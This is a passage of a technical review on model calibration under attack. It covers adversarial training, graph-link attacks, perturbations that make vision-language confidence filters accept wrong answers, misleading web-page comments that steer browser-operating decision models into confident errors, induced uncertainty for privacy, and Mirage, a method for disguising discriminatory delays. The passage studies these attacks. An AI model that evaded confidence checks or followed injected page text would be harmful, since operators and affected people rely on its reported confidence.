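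Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, using a signed version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that shows whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. On unaltered images, 21 of the 23 were underconfident. After an attack designed to raise confidence, only nine were overconfident on average.

That average overstates the protection. For one CIFAR-10 network, the attack changed the signed error from 0.11 underconfident to 0.01 overconfident, so the network looked better calibrated under attack. False confidence can offset a model's underconfidence in the average while still raising its confidence in wrong answers.

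The range of entropy an attacker can reach is more informative. On CIFAR-10, where entropy can't exceed 2.30, the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy the attacks produced for an image was 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the network. These figures exclude one network for which the researchers consider their attack unreliable. On ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91, the average gap was 1.35 to 2.27. Although these networks resist manipulation, an attacker can still change their entropy considerably.

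The researchers also raised the confidence of six of the CIFAR-10 networks on unfamiliar photographs, which showed objects outside the ten classes. Without the attack, entropy distinguished these from familiar photographs with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Under attack, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth, which was then usually more certain about the unfamiliar photographs than about the familiar ones.

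Ledda and colleagues did not run the same tests on an ordinarily trained network, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ordinary EfficientNet with an adversarially trained one and concluded that the training gave no significant protection, although their figures show some benefit against smaller changes. With changes of up to 0.05 percent, the AURC (lower is better) was 0.145 for the adversarially trained network and 0.292 for the ordinary one. With changes of up to 0.5 percent, the two were about equal, at 0.570 and 0.553. Galil and El-Yaniv's adversarially trained network came from work that used adversarial examples to improve accuracy, while the 23 networks came from a public collection trained to resist attack, which may explain much of the disagreement. Adversarial training is probably worth using where attacks are likely, but the operator should recalibrate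 the model afterwards and shouldn't rely on it to catch unfamiliar inputs.

### Changing the connections instead of the input

In the fraud example, the attacker changes whom an account deals with but not the account's own details. Fraud detection systems often use a graph neural network, which classifies each item in a network from its own features and those of its neighbours. In June 2026, Dang and colleagues tested how well these models stay calibrated when an attacker with full knowledge of the model can add or remove links to the target item.

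In 100 attempts, the attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average without changing any labels. Adding and removing links at random lowered it by 0.24, so an attacker could produce much of the effect without any skill. Ordinary errors in the records of who is linked to whom might therefore lower confidence in a similar way.

The damage depended on how the developer had calibrated the model. The table compares temperature scaling with DCGC, a method that gives more weight to informative links, on four standard datasets of linked scientific papers. It shows the ECE before and after an attack that makes the model underconfident.

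| Dataset | Temperature scaling, before | After | DCGC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| CoraML | 0.016 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| PubMed | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 0.065 |

The two methods start out about equal, but only DCGC stays close to its original level. A test on clean data would not show this difference.

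Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. This is true for false doubt, where the worst an attacker can do is push every output to almost uniform. Confidence is then $1/C$ for $C$ classes, and the ECE is accuracy minus $1/C$, so a model with ten classes and 90 percent accuracy could reach an ECE of 0.80. Their formula for false confidence can't be right, because it gives 0.90 for a ten-class model that is always correct and always reports a confidence of 1, although such a model is perfectly calibrated. The worst case for false confidence is an ECE equal to the error rate, so greater accuracy makes a model less vulnerable to it.

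### Identical answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about an image, and an operator can accept or reject each answer according to the model's confidence in it. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could subvert this filter by making faint changes to the image. They required the model's full answer to stay identical, character for character.

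The study covered four open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions. For each pairing of model and question set, the researchers took 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and measured confidence in seven ways, including token probabilities and probes on the activations. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Without an attack, the median AUROC over the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attacker knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve pairings, so wrong answers almost always got higher confidence than correct ones.

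An attacker without that knowledge can use the model's own confidence as a guide, lowering it where it is high and raising it where it is low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the measures, and the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is a weaker reversal but still worse than chance. The attack works because the original confidence was informative, so a better confidence measure also gives this attacker a better guide.

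The researchers used the models' activations to build a filter that accepts or rejects answers, and set its threshold so that it accepted 10 percent of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, the filter accepted up to 84.8 percent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one combination, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4 to 18.2 percent, while accepting every answer would have given 50 percent.

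None of the defences tested fully solved the problem. Training a probe to withstand the attack also removed the information that had made it useful. A second, independently trained model that checked the answers worked better, but only while the attacker couldn't reach it. It became less reliable once the attacker could send it queries, and it failed as badly as the internal measures once the attacker had full access. Operators should therefore keep such a checker private. The main tests did not cover methods that ask the model several times and compare the answers, so those may resist the attack better or worse.

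### When the answer changes too

With text, it is harder to change confidence alone. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) made small changes to the wording of questions, such as synonyms and typing errors, to lower language models' stated confidence. Most of their tests used Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old. The most effective word-level attack lowered stated confidence on 42.5 percent of questions, by an average of 17.6 points on those questions. But it also changed 42 percent of the model's correct answers and 74 percent of its wrong ones, so it was an attack on accuracy as much as on confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell less, by an average of 11.1 points on 37.9 percent of questions. The common defences they tried were mostly ineffective, and some made the models more vulnerable.

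Obadinma and Zhu also tried altered sentences that other researchers had designed to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. Stated confidence fell by 5 percent at most, which they count as robustness. But accuracy fell on these sentences, so a well-calibrated model should have become less confident.

False evidence exposes the same fault in current systems. In November 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues' *Too Fast to Doubt?* tested four decision models, which choose an action and report a probability for it without first writing out any reasoning. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Microsoft Decision-1 and two versions of Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Software can use them to operate a web browser, where they read text written by strangers.

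The researchers built 1,440 simple arithmetic tasks on artificial web pages. Each page had a clean version and two versions with different misleading comments. For example, the records might give A as 2 and B as 3, and the task might be to decide whether A is larger. One comment would be that A is larger, and the other would be that the figures stand for different numbers. The records stayed correct and visible.

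On clean pages, the models were right 91.0 percent of the time, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026. In 81.2 percent of the tasks, at least one of the two comments led the model to the wrong answer the researchers had chosen. The ECE rose to 0.367 with comments that stated false conclusions and to 0.361 with comments that misread the evidence. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, the model had a confidence of at least 0.8 in most of its errors on tasks it had solved on the clean page. Raising the confidence threshold didn't filter out these errors, and it sometimes increased the share of errors among the remaining decisions.

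Comments that stated a false conclusion succeeded more often as the arithmetic got harder, presumably because the models could not check the conclusion. Comments that gave a false reading of the evidence worked best on easy tasks, where the models calculated correctly from the wrong numbers. Resistance to one kind of comment did not predict resistance to the other. On comparisons of two numbers, for example, the newer version of Jev followed 6 percent of the false conclusions but 82 percent of the false readings.

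Telling the models to treat outside comments with caution made false conclusions less successful, but it made false readings more successful for three of the four models. Letting a model reason briefly helped much more. On 48 of the tasks, Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which is built on the same base model but can reason before it answers. GPT-6 Luna used fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average and was 95.8 percent accurate on the misleading pages, compared with 38.5 percent for Luna Decisions. The average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. The sample is small. A short calculation from the records was also enough to expose every false comment, so reasoning may help less when a page contains nothing to check a claim against.

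## How can a model be made uncertain about particular people's data?

The attacks above change the model's inputs. A provider can instead change the model's weights so that it is uncertain about chosen inputs and stays confident about the rest. Ashiq and colleagues propose this to protect people from predictions based on bad data, a goal they call test-time privacy.

In their main example, a company releases a skin classifier as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Somebody posts a photo of a harmless birthmark on a public health forum, and a compression error distorts it. A health insurer collects photos from the forum and runs them through the downloaded classifier, which confidently labels the distorted photo melanoma. The insurer adds the result to the person's risk profile and refuses cover. Similar errors could follow from a corrupted criminal record, rent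 history or accident report.

The proposal assumes that the provider means well and knows which inputs are corrupted, but does not know which prediction would do harm or who would use it. An insurer might want "melanoma" as a reason to refuse cover, while a lawyer defending a doctor against a malpractice claim might want "benign". The adversary has the distorted photo and the complete model, and succeeds by obtaining a confident prediction to act on. Because any class might be harmful, the safest output gives every class equal probability.

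### Why the usual protections leave the verdict in place

The simplest protection is a filter that recognises the photo and hides the output. This can work on a hosted service, where users see only what the provider sends back, but anyone who downloads the model can delete the filter. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) presents a method for altering outputs without changing the weights, and notes that the method gives no privacy against someone who holds the original weights. Users of a hosted service can also detect such a method if the model has to run twice on inputs that trigger it, because those responses take longer. Running the model twice on every input would remove this difference.

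Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any one training example. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is negligible, and a model trained with the distorted photo labels it melanoma 90 percent of the time. The chance of any other label is then 10 percent. Training without the photo could raise that chance by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, to 11 percent, so the model would still label the photo melanoma at least 89 percent of the time. Differential privacy makes it hard to find out whether the photo was in the training data, but for the same reason, leaving the photo out hardly changes how the model labels it.

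Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model, often because the person concerned has asked for it. The result is usually judged against a model retrained from scratch without those examples. Even retraining wouldn't make the model uncertain here, because it would still learn to classify the photo as melanoma from the other melanoma photos in the training data. When Ashiq and colleagues retrained a house-number network without 100 chosen images, its average confidence on them fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The largest fall in their tests, on CIFAR-100, was from 0.91 to 0.78.

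*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports a related effect in vision-language models. After unlearning, tests could still recover a person's medication in 99 percent of cases and nationality in 83 percent, but an ID number in only 31 percent. Many people share a medication or a nationality, so the remaining training data can still reinforce those values. Shared values are also easier to guess, which may explain part of the difference.

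Some unlearning methods train the model to give a wrong label instead of making it uncertain. But a wrong label can do harm, for example if a doctor using the classifier sees "benign" for a real melanoma. With two classes, anyone who knows that an input is protected can also recover the original label by choosing the other one. With three classes, ruling out the reported label raises the chance of guessing the original from a third to a half. With 100 classes the gain is negligible, and the main danger is the false label itself. A uniform output doesn't support any label or rule one out.

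### Can a working model violate privacy?

Many privacy researchers hold that a model doesn't violate anyone's privacy by working as intended, and that any leak happened when the photo became public. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and others, 2021) made this case in defense of the US census's privacy system. Critics had pointed out that people's ethnicity could still be predicted from their names and where they lived. The researchers compared this to predicting a smoker's cancer risk from a study showing that smoking causes cancer, which reveals nothing about the patients in the study. They also argued that the ethnicity prediction describes a statistical relationship and not the individual, because it changes if the person moves to another part of the country.

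*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a technical reason for drawing the line there. If everything an observer learned about a person from a data release counted as a privacy violation, publishing the link between smoking and cancer would count as one.

Ashiq and colleagues reply that this overlooks how people use models. Developers and users work with freely available data, some of which is obsolete, corrupted or confidential, and a confident prediction about such data can do harm even though the data is public. They add that people learn not to act on some of what they know, such as the contents of a confidential document or something they have since found to be false.

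The two sides mean different things by privacy. Differential privacy concerns what a data release discloses, while Ashiq and colleagues include freedom from unfair interference. Under Bun and colleagues' proposed test, the melanoma classification isn't about the person, because an undamaged photo of the same birthmark would presumably be classified differently. For the same reason, the classification doesn't belong in the person's file. The complaint is more like asking to correct a false credit report than demanding secrecy. The remaining dispute is over who should correct the error. The insurer chose to rely on a photo from a forum, and a rule against doing so would protect people whichever model the insurer used. Changing the model is most useful where nobody can enforce such a rule.

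### Training for a uniform output

The method of Ashiq and colleagues fine-tunes the whole network towards two aims at once, uniform outputs for the protected images and accuracy on all others. Let $D_f$ be the protected set and $D_r$ the retained set, which contains the rest of the training data. With $C$ classes, the new weights should minimise

$$\theta \sum_{x \in D_f} \bigl[\ln C - H(p(x))\bigr] \;+\; (1-\theta) \sum_{(x,y) \in D_r} \bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr],$$

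where $H$ is the entropy of the output and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The first sum is zero when every protected image gets a uniform output. With three classes, the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11 and adds 0.99 to the sum, close to the maximum of 1.10. The second sum is the ordinary training loss. Outlier exposure has almost the same objective, but it applies the penalty to images that belong to none of the classes.

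Weights that reach the lowest possible total are Pareto optimal, which means that no other weights lower one sum without raising the other. Any weights that did would have a lower total.

To make a model uncertain about protected images, the provider has to keep them and train on them, whereas unlearning should produce a model like one that never saw them. Ashiq and colleagues point out that a model can't be certified for both induced uncertainty and unlearning on the same data. Some unlearning methods don't need the data, including the one in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). In one of that paper's tests, the output became much more uniform while the internal activations hardly changed, so a uniform output doesn't prove that a network no longer contains the answer.

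More training can weaken the protection. After 30 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with $\theta$ = 0.75 had an average confidence of 0.23 on the protected images and a test accuracy of 85.3 percent. After 100 passes, accuracy had recovered to 94.0 percent, but confidence was back up to 0.77. Ashiq and colleagues explain that the penalty on confidence dominates training at first, but once it shrinks, the ordinary loss takes over and undoes part of the protection. They therefore stop training large networks early, when confidence is low enough and accuracy high enough.

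### How well it works

Ashiq and colleagues measure success by the confidence distance, which for one image is

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\; \max_c p_c - \frac{1}{C}\Bigr\}.$$

The confidence distance is the model's confidence minus the confidence of a uniform output. The skin classifier has three classes and a confidence of 0.665, so its confidence distance is 0.665 − 1/3, or about 0.33. The table gives averages over 100 protected images, with $\theta$ = 0.75. ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers, and ViT-B is the larger of the two.

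| Images and network | Confidence distance before | After | Test accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-50 | 0.980 | 0.280 | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.898 | 0.377 | 95.3% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.900 | 0.270 | 95.2% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.902 | 0.298 | 78.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-S | 0.942 | 0.036 | 90.1% | 85.1% |
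| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 0.972 | 0.074 | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.812 | 0.197 | 83.5% | 81.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT-S | 0.698 | 0.057 | 84.4% | 81.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT-B | 0.822 | 0.037 | 91.7% | 88.3% |

On house numbers, the confidence distance fell more than threefold. The paper's text reports accuracy losses of 0.01 percent on the retained images and 0.04 percent on the test images, but its table shows losses of 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points, which are still small. The ResNets trained on CIFAR lost between 5 and 13 points of test accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the "marginal drops" in the paper's abstract. The vision transformers came close to uniform outputs and lost about 3 to 5 points.

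An average confidence distance can hide people whom the method failed to protect. With 100 classes, as in the house-number test, an average of 0.28 could mean that the model has a confidence of 0.29 on every image, or that its outputs are uniform on 72 percent of images and as confident as before on the other 28 percent. The measure also doesn't account for related classes. Suppose a skin classifier has ten classes, three of which are cancers, and gives each cancer a probability of 0.30. The confidence distance is only 0.20, but an insurer can add the three probabilities to get a 90 percent chance of cancer.

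The tests also differ from the motivating case of the distorted birthmark. None used medical images or tabular records, and the protected images were ordinary ones. The original networks' accuracy on these images was at least 96 percent where the paper reports it, so the method was mostly removing justified confidence. It is unknown whether removing misplaced confidence, as the method would for the birthmark, is easier or harder.

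Ashiq and colleagues compared the method with simpler alternatives. One adds many slightly altered copies of each protected image to the training data, with random labels, and retrains the network. On images of house numbers, this did better than their own method, with a confidence distance of 0.013 and a test accuracy of 99.4 percent. But with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 the distance stayed at 0.818, and on CIFAR-100 test accuracy fell to 17.6 percent. Another, label differential privacy, limits what a model reveals about the labels of its training data. On house numbers, it lowered confidence on the protected images as much as the main method did, but had the same effect on everyone else's images.

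The results depend heavily on $\theta$. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.85 cut the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy from 90.0 to 56.0 percent, and at 0.95 the network did no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, a $\theta$ of 0.25 gave a test accuracy of 77.5 percent and a confidence distance of 0.252, both better than the 65.5 percent and 0.298 at 0.75. These are single runs, but they suggest that 0.75 was a poor choice for CIFAR-100 and that training with it did not find Pareto optimal weights.

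Protecting more people can also weaken the protection. When the protected set grew from 100 to 5,000 images, the confidence distance rose from 0.298 to 0.613 on CIFAR-100 but fell from 0.270 to 0.176 on CIFAR-10.

### What the theory guarantees

Ashiq and colleagues prove a bound on how far the outputs for the protected set can be from uniform. The argument has three steps.

1. A model with uniform outputs everywhere has no loss on the protected set and a loss of $\ln C$ on each retained image, or $|D_r| \ln C$ in total.
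2. The best weights have a weighted total at least as low as that model's. Their loss on the protected set is therefore at most $\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}|D_r| \ln C$.
3. Pinsker's inequality turns this loss into a limit on $d$, the largest gap between any class probability and $1/C$:

$$d \le \sqrt{2\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,|D_r| \ln C}.$$

With $\theta$ = 0.75, 50,000 retained images and ten classes, the bound is $\sqrt{2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 50{,}000 \times 2.303}$, or about 277. But $d$ is a difference between probabilities, and with ten classes it can't exceed 0.9. The bound drops below 0.9 only when $\theta$ is above 0.999996, and the CIFAR-10 network was already useless at $\theta$ = 0.95. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the low confidence in the table, which is an experimental result.

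The bound is so loose because it sums the losses of a model that has learned nothing about the 50,000 retained images. If both sums were averages and the last step used a sharper inequality, the same argument would limit $d$ to about 0.62 for the average protected image. Even this limit would hold only for weights that minimize the total, and early stopping deliberately ends training before then.

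A second variant of the method comes with a certificate, which should let a third party verify that the provider has applied the protection.

1. The provider computes the gradient $\nabla$ and the matrix of second derivatives $H$ of the weighted loss at the original weights $w^*$, and takes a Newton step to $\tilde{w} = w^* - (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla$. This leads to the point where the loss would be lowest if it were quadratic. For example, the loss $(w-3)^2$ has a slope of −4 and a second derivative of 2 at $w = 1$, so with $\lambda = 0$ the step leads to $1 + 4/2 = 3$, the exact minimum. The small number $\lambda$ makes it possible to invert the matrix.
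2. The loss of a real model isn't quadratic, so the provider calculates a limit $\Delta$ on the distance between $\tilde{w}$ and the true minimum.
3. The provider adds Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation $\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$.

The noise hides the remaining distance by making the result statistically hard to distinguish from the best weights with the same noise added, in the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ sense of differential privacy. The certificate therefore concerns closeness to the best weights. Any guarantee that those weights give uniform outputs comes from the bound above, which is uninformative at practical values of $\theta$. The certificate also describes a random procedure, so a third party who sees only the finished weights can't confirm that the provider followed it.

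The only test of this variant used logistic regression, a single-layer model, on handwritten digits. Ashiq and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.001 and acknowledge that this makes $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ large. The guarantee is meant for an $\varepsilon$ below 1. With $\delta$ = 0.00001, $\varepsilon$ would be about 4,800 even if $\Delta$ were only 1. The paper's formula and settings give a $\Delta$ of about 2 million, which makes $\varepsilon$ close to 10 billion, too large for the certificate to rule anything out.

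Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the confidence distance from 0.807 to 0.154, while test accuracy fell from 91.8 to 88.6 percent. The certified Newton step that followed made both worse, raising the distance to 0.280 and lowering accuracy to 87.2 percent. With 500 protected images, accuracy dropped to 5.9 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten digits.

### Altered copies and similar images

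An adversary who has the model's weights can look for small changes to a protected photo that restore the model's confidence. Ashiq and colleagues tried adding random noise and searching step by step for the most effective change. The search could change each pixel by at most 0.8 percent of the brightness range for the first three datasets in the table and 3 percent for the handwritten digits. The table gives the confidence distance on the protected images after fine-tuning.

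| Images and network | Unaltered | With random noise | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-50 | 0.289 | 0.519 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.270 | 0.336 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.298 | 0.276 | 0.468 |
| Handwritten digits, ResNet-18 | 0.070 | 0.116 | 0.638 |

The search raised confidence in every case, though not to its original level. On house numbers, random noise alone restored about a third of the lost confidence. This is worrying because photos also change without any attack, for example when a website recompresses them.

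Ashiq and colleagues defend the method by arguing that the restored confidence is mostly in wrong answers. On CIFAR-100, the model's top guess was right for 48 percent of the protected images before the search and 11 percent after it. On house numbers, however, that share rose from 40 to 53 percent. The insurer in their example also needs only a confident verdict, and that verdict was wrong from the start.

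The researchers also checked what happens to other people's images. For each protected image, they found the test image with the most similar pixels. The house-number network still classified 95 percent of these neighbours correctly, and its confidence distance on them fell only from 0.982 to 0.939. The ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100 was affected more, with its accuracy on the neighbours falling from 78 to 66 percent and its confidence distance from 0.778 to 0.484. Ashiq and colleagues conclude that an adversary can't get around the protection by querying similar images. The results show that most other people keep a usable classifier, at least on house numbers, but not that a copy of the protected photo is safe.

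These two aims conflict. The training objective rewards confidence on every image outside the protected set, and an altered copy is outside it unless the provider adds it. During training, the provider could search around each protected photo for the most confidently classified nearby image and penalise the model's confidence on it too, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. Ashiq and colleagues didn't try this. It would probably work for slight changes of brightness, but a cropped or rotated copy can differ from the original in more pixels than a photo of someone else's birthmark does. A limit on pixel differences loose enough to cover every copy of one person's photo would then also cover photos of other people. Adding likely crops and rotations to the protected set would help, but it would make the set larger, and on CIFAR-100 larger sets had weaker protection.

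The protection should not cover a new, undamaged photo of the same birthmark, because the person in the example doesn't object to a correct verdict. Someone who wants no verdict at all would need a model that recognises the birthmark in any photo, which is a different and harder task.

The distorted photo in the example may never have been in the training data. To test this case, Ashiq and colleagues fine-tuned each network on some of the test images before protecting them, so the network had already seen the images when the protection began. Fine-tuning also requires labels, which may be hard to assign to a badly distorted photo. Ashiq and colleagues describe the results as similar to those for training images, but when the added test images made up half of the protected set, the confidence distance was higher in five of the seven combinations of dataset and network. With a ResNet-50 on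 CIFAR-10, for example, it was 0.390 instead of 0.270.

### Who decides which data to protect?

The method requires somebody to give the provider a list of corrupted inputs. The person with the birthmark would have to notice that the photo was damaged, guess that a classifier would misjudge it, find out which classifiers insurers use, and send the photo to every provider. An insurer who had already downloaded the old weights could keep using them, so for an open-weight model the protection works reliably only if it is in place before the first release.

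Releasing a new version of a model can also expose the people it is meant to protect. *UnlearnShield* (2026) presents a defence against attacks that reconstruct forgotten data by comparing a model's weights before and after unlearning. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) tests several attacks, including one in which an outsider tries to tell which chest X-rays a model has unlearned. Both papers concern unlearning, but test-time privacy also leaves two versions of the weights in circulation, and particular photos account for the difference between them.

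Ashiq and colleagues don't count it as a violation if someone discovers that a photo is in the protected set, but the discovery could matter a great deal to the person in the photo. A model that is confident about nearly everyone but gives one photo a uniform output suggests that somebody asked for protection, and an insurer might treat the request as a sign of something to hide.

Some requests will also conflict with other people's interests. A patient with a real melanoma might want to keep the diagnosis from an insurer, but a doctor who uses the same model would then get a uniform output too. Requests based on corrupted data are easier to check, because the provider can compare the damaged file with the original photo. Ashiq and colleagues also mention obsolete and confidential data. In those cases the model's verdict may be correct, and the decision to suppress it depends on a judgement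 about who should know. They leave that judgement to the provider and propose no way for anyone else to review the list.

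## How can induced uncertainty be used to deny people a service?

Lowering a model's confidence can protect people, but a company can also use it to turn them away. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants but fears that a regulator would notice if it refused them openly. The lender trains its model to report low confidence on that group. Under the usual rule for doubtful cases, their applications then go to a slow review with burdensome requirements, and many applicants give up. The lender can describe the delays as caution because it has not refused anyone.

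Rabanser and colleagues call this technique Mirage. The model's owner changes the model itself, so unlike the outsider attacks described earlier, Mirage doesn't require tampering with anyone's application.

### Why refusals and accuracy look normal

Suppose 1,000 people from the targeted group apply for a loan. An unmanipulated model would approve 700 and refuse 300, and 90 percent of its repayment predictions would be correct. After the manipulation, all 1,000 applications go to review. Suppose 600 people give up, and the reviewers approve and refuse the rest in the same proportions as the unmanipulated model.

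| | Honest model | Lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 700 | 280 |
| Refusals | 300 | 120 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the model's predictions | 90% | 90% |
| Applications without a decision | 0 | 600 |

An auditor who counts refusals sees an improvement from 300 to 120, although 420 fewer people get a loan. Testing the model on past loans with known outcomes doesn't reveal the problem either, because the manipulation is designed to leave the model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. If the auditor scores only the cases that the model answered, the targeted group drops out of the test.

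Counting the applications that never reached a decision would reveal the 600 missing people, and comparing waiting times would reveal the delays. Neither would prove that anyone had tampered with the model, because genuine uncertainty about a group can have the same effects. Mirage differs from genuine uncertainty because the model is right about the group far more often than its confidence implies.

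### Lowering confidence while keeping the answer

The owner first chooses a target region, the part of the input space where confidence should fall. A rule about the applicant's details can define it, or a collection of examples can. Outside the region, the model trains with the ordinary loss. Inside it, training pushes the output towards a target distribution that is almost uniform but slightly favours the correct class. With $C$ classes and a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the target probabilities are

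$$t_c = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } c \text{ is the correct class,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for every other class.} \end{cases}$$

With two classes and $\varepsilon$ = 0.10, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45. With 20 classes and $\varepsilon$ = 0.15, the correct answer gets 0.19 and each of the others 0.04. A model that requires a confidence of 0.7 would withhold both answers, even though the correct class is the most probable in both cases and, in the second, about 4.5 times as probable as any other.

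The model learns this pattern from labelled examples, but it must then apply it to new applicants whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A short calculation shows why the likeliest answer tends to stay on top. The loss inside the region is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the output from the target, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose that a share $q_c$ of the inputs like a given one belong to class $c$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the average loss is lowest when the probability of each class is proportional to

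$$r^{\,q_c}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{C\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here $r$ is the ratio of the target probability of the correct class to that of any other class. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, $r$ is above one, so the class with the largest share gets the highest probability. With two classes and $\varepsilon$ = 0.10, $r$ is 1.22. An applicant whose chance of repaying is 90 percent gets a probability of 0.54 for "will repay", and one whose chance is 60 percent gets 0.51. Both go to review, but the lender can still see which is the better risk.

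If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $r$ is one and every class gets the same probability regardless of the evidence. This is the uniform output that Ashiq and colleagues use to protect people. A real network only approximates the ideal output. The correct class usually still gets the highest probability, but small errors can rank a wrong class first when the margin is narrow.

### What the feasibility lemma proves

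Rabanser and colleagues also prove that a model's owner can alter its confidence in a chosen region of inputs without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The owner defines the region by setting a lower and an upper limit for some of the input features, such as an age between 25 and 35 and a loan between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars. For any feed-forward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, the owner can build a second network that gives the same logits outside the region and adds a fixed amount to each logit inside it. The owner chooses these amounts, which may differ between classes but can't be negative.

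The proof describes how to build the second network by adding units to the original.

1. For each chosen feature, some of the new units respond only above the lower limit and others only below the upper limit.
2. A further unit combines the two signals and responds only when the feature lies between the limits.
3. The network carries this response to the output layer, where it adds the chosen amounts to the logits.

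The lemma's wording is slightly too strong for ReLU networks, because their outputs can't jump at the edge of a region. The added amount must build up across a strip along the edge, but the builder can make this strip as thin as desired, so the correction matters little in practice.

A more important limitation is that applying the same shift to every input in the region does not by itself keep every label correct. Suppose a lender's model has two classes, "repays" and "defaults", and someone adds 2.5 to the logit for "defaults".

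| Applicant | Original logits (repays, defaults) | Original answer | New logits | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | repays, 0.95 | 3, 2.5 | repays, 0.62 |
| B | 2, 0 | repays, 0.88 | 2, 2.5 | defaults, 0.62 |
| C | 0, 3 | defaults, 0.95 | 0, 5.5 | defaults, 0.996 |

The shift lowers confidence for applicant A as intended, but it reverses the answer for B and makes the model more confident about C. Adding 2.5 to both logits would change neither the answers nor the confidence. The lemma therefore shows that an owner can manipulate confidence in one region without affecting the rest, but it doesn't show that the model stays accurate inside that region. The evidence for accuracy there comes from experiments with the training method.

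The lemma also implies that auditors cannot rule out abuse just because they have proof that a company's outputs came from its model, since the model itself may contain the induced uncertainty.

### Accuracy on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues trained and calibrated an ordinary model for each of five tasks, then fine-tuned it with Mirage.

- In the synthetic task, the model sorted points from three overlapping clouds, and the target was a rectangle inside one of them.
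- For CIFAR-100, it sorted photographs into 20 broad categories, and the target was willows, one of five kinds of tree in the same category.
- For UTKFace, a collection of portraits, it assigned each face to one of 12 age groups, and the target was white men.
- For Credit, it predicted whether borrowers would repay, and the target was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan.
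- For Adult, a collection of census records, it predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars, and the target was married people in professional jobs.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage, averaged over five runs. The last column shows what happened when the researchers set $\varepsilon$ to zero.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | All inputs, before | After | Target region, before | After | Target region, $\varepsilon$ = 0 |
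|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.15 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 6.1 |
| UTKFace | 0.15 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 9.1 |
| Credit | 0.20 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 51.3 |
| Adult | 0.10 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 50.8 |

When $\varepsilon$ was above zero, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points in every case, both overall and inside the target region. An auditor who tested accuracy would find nothing unusual, even if they knew which group to examine.

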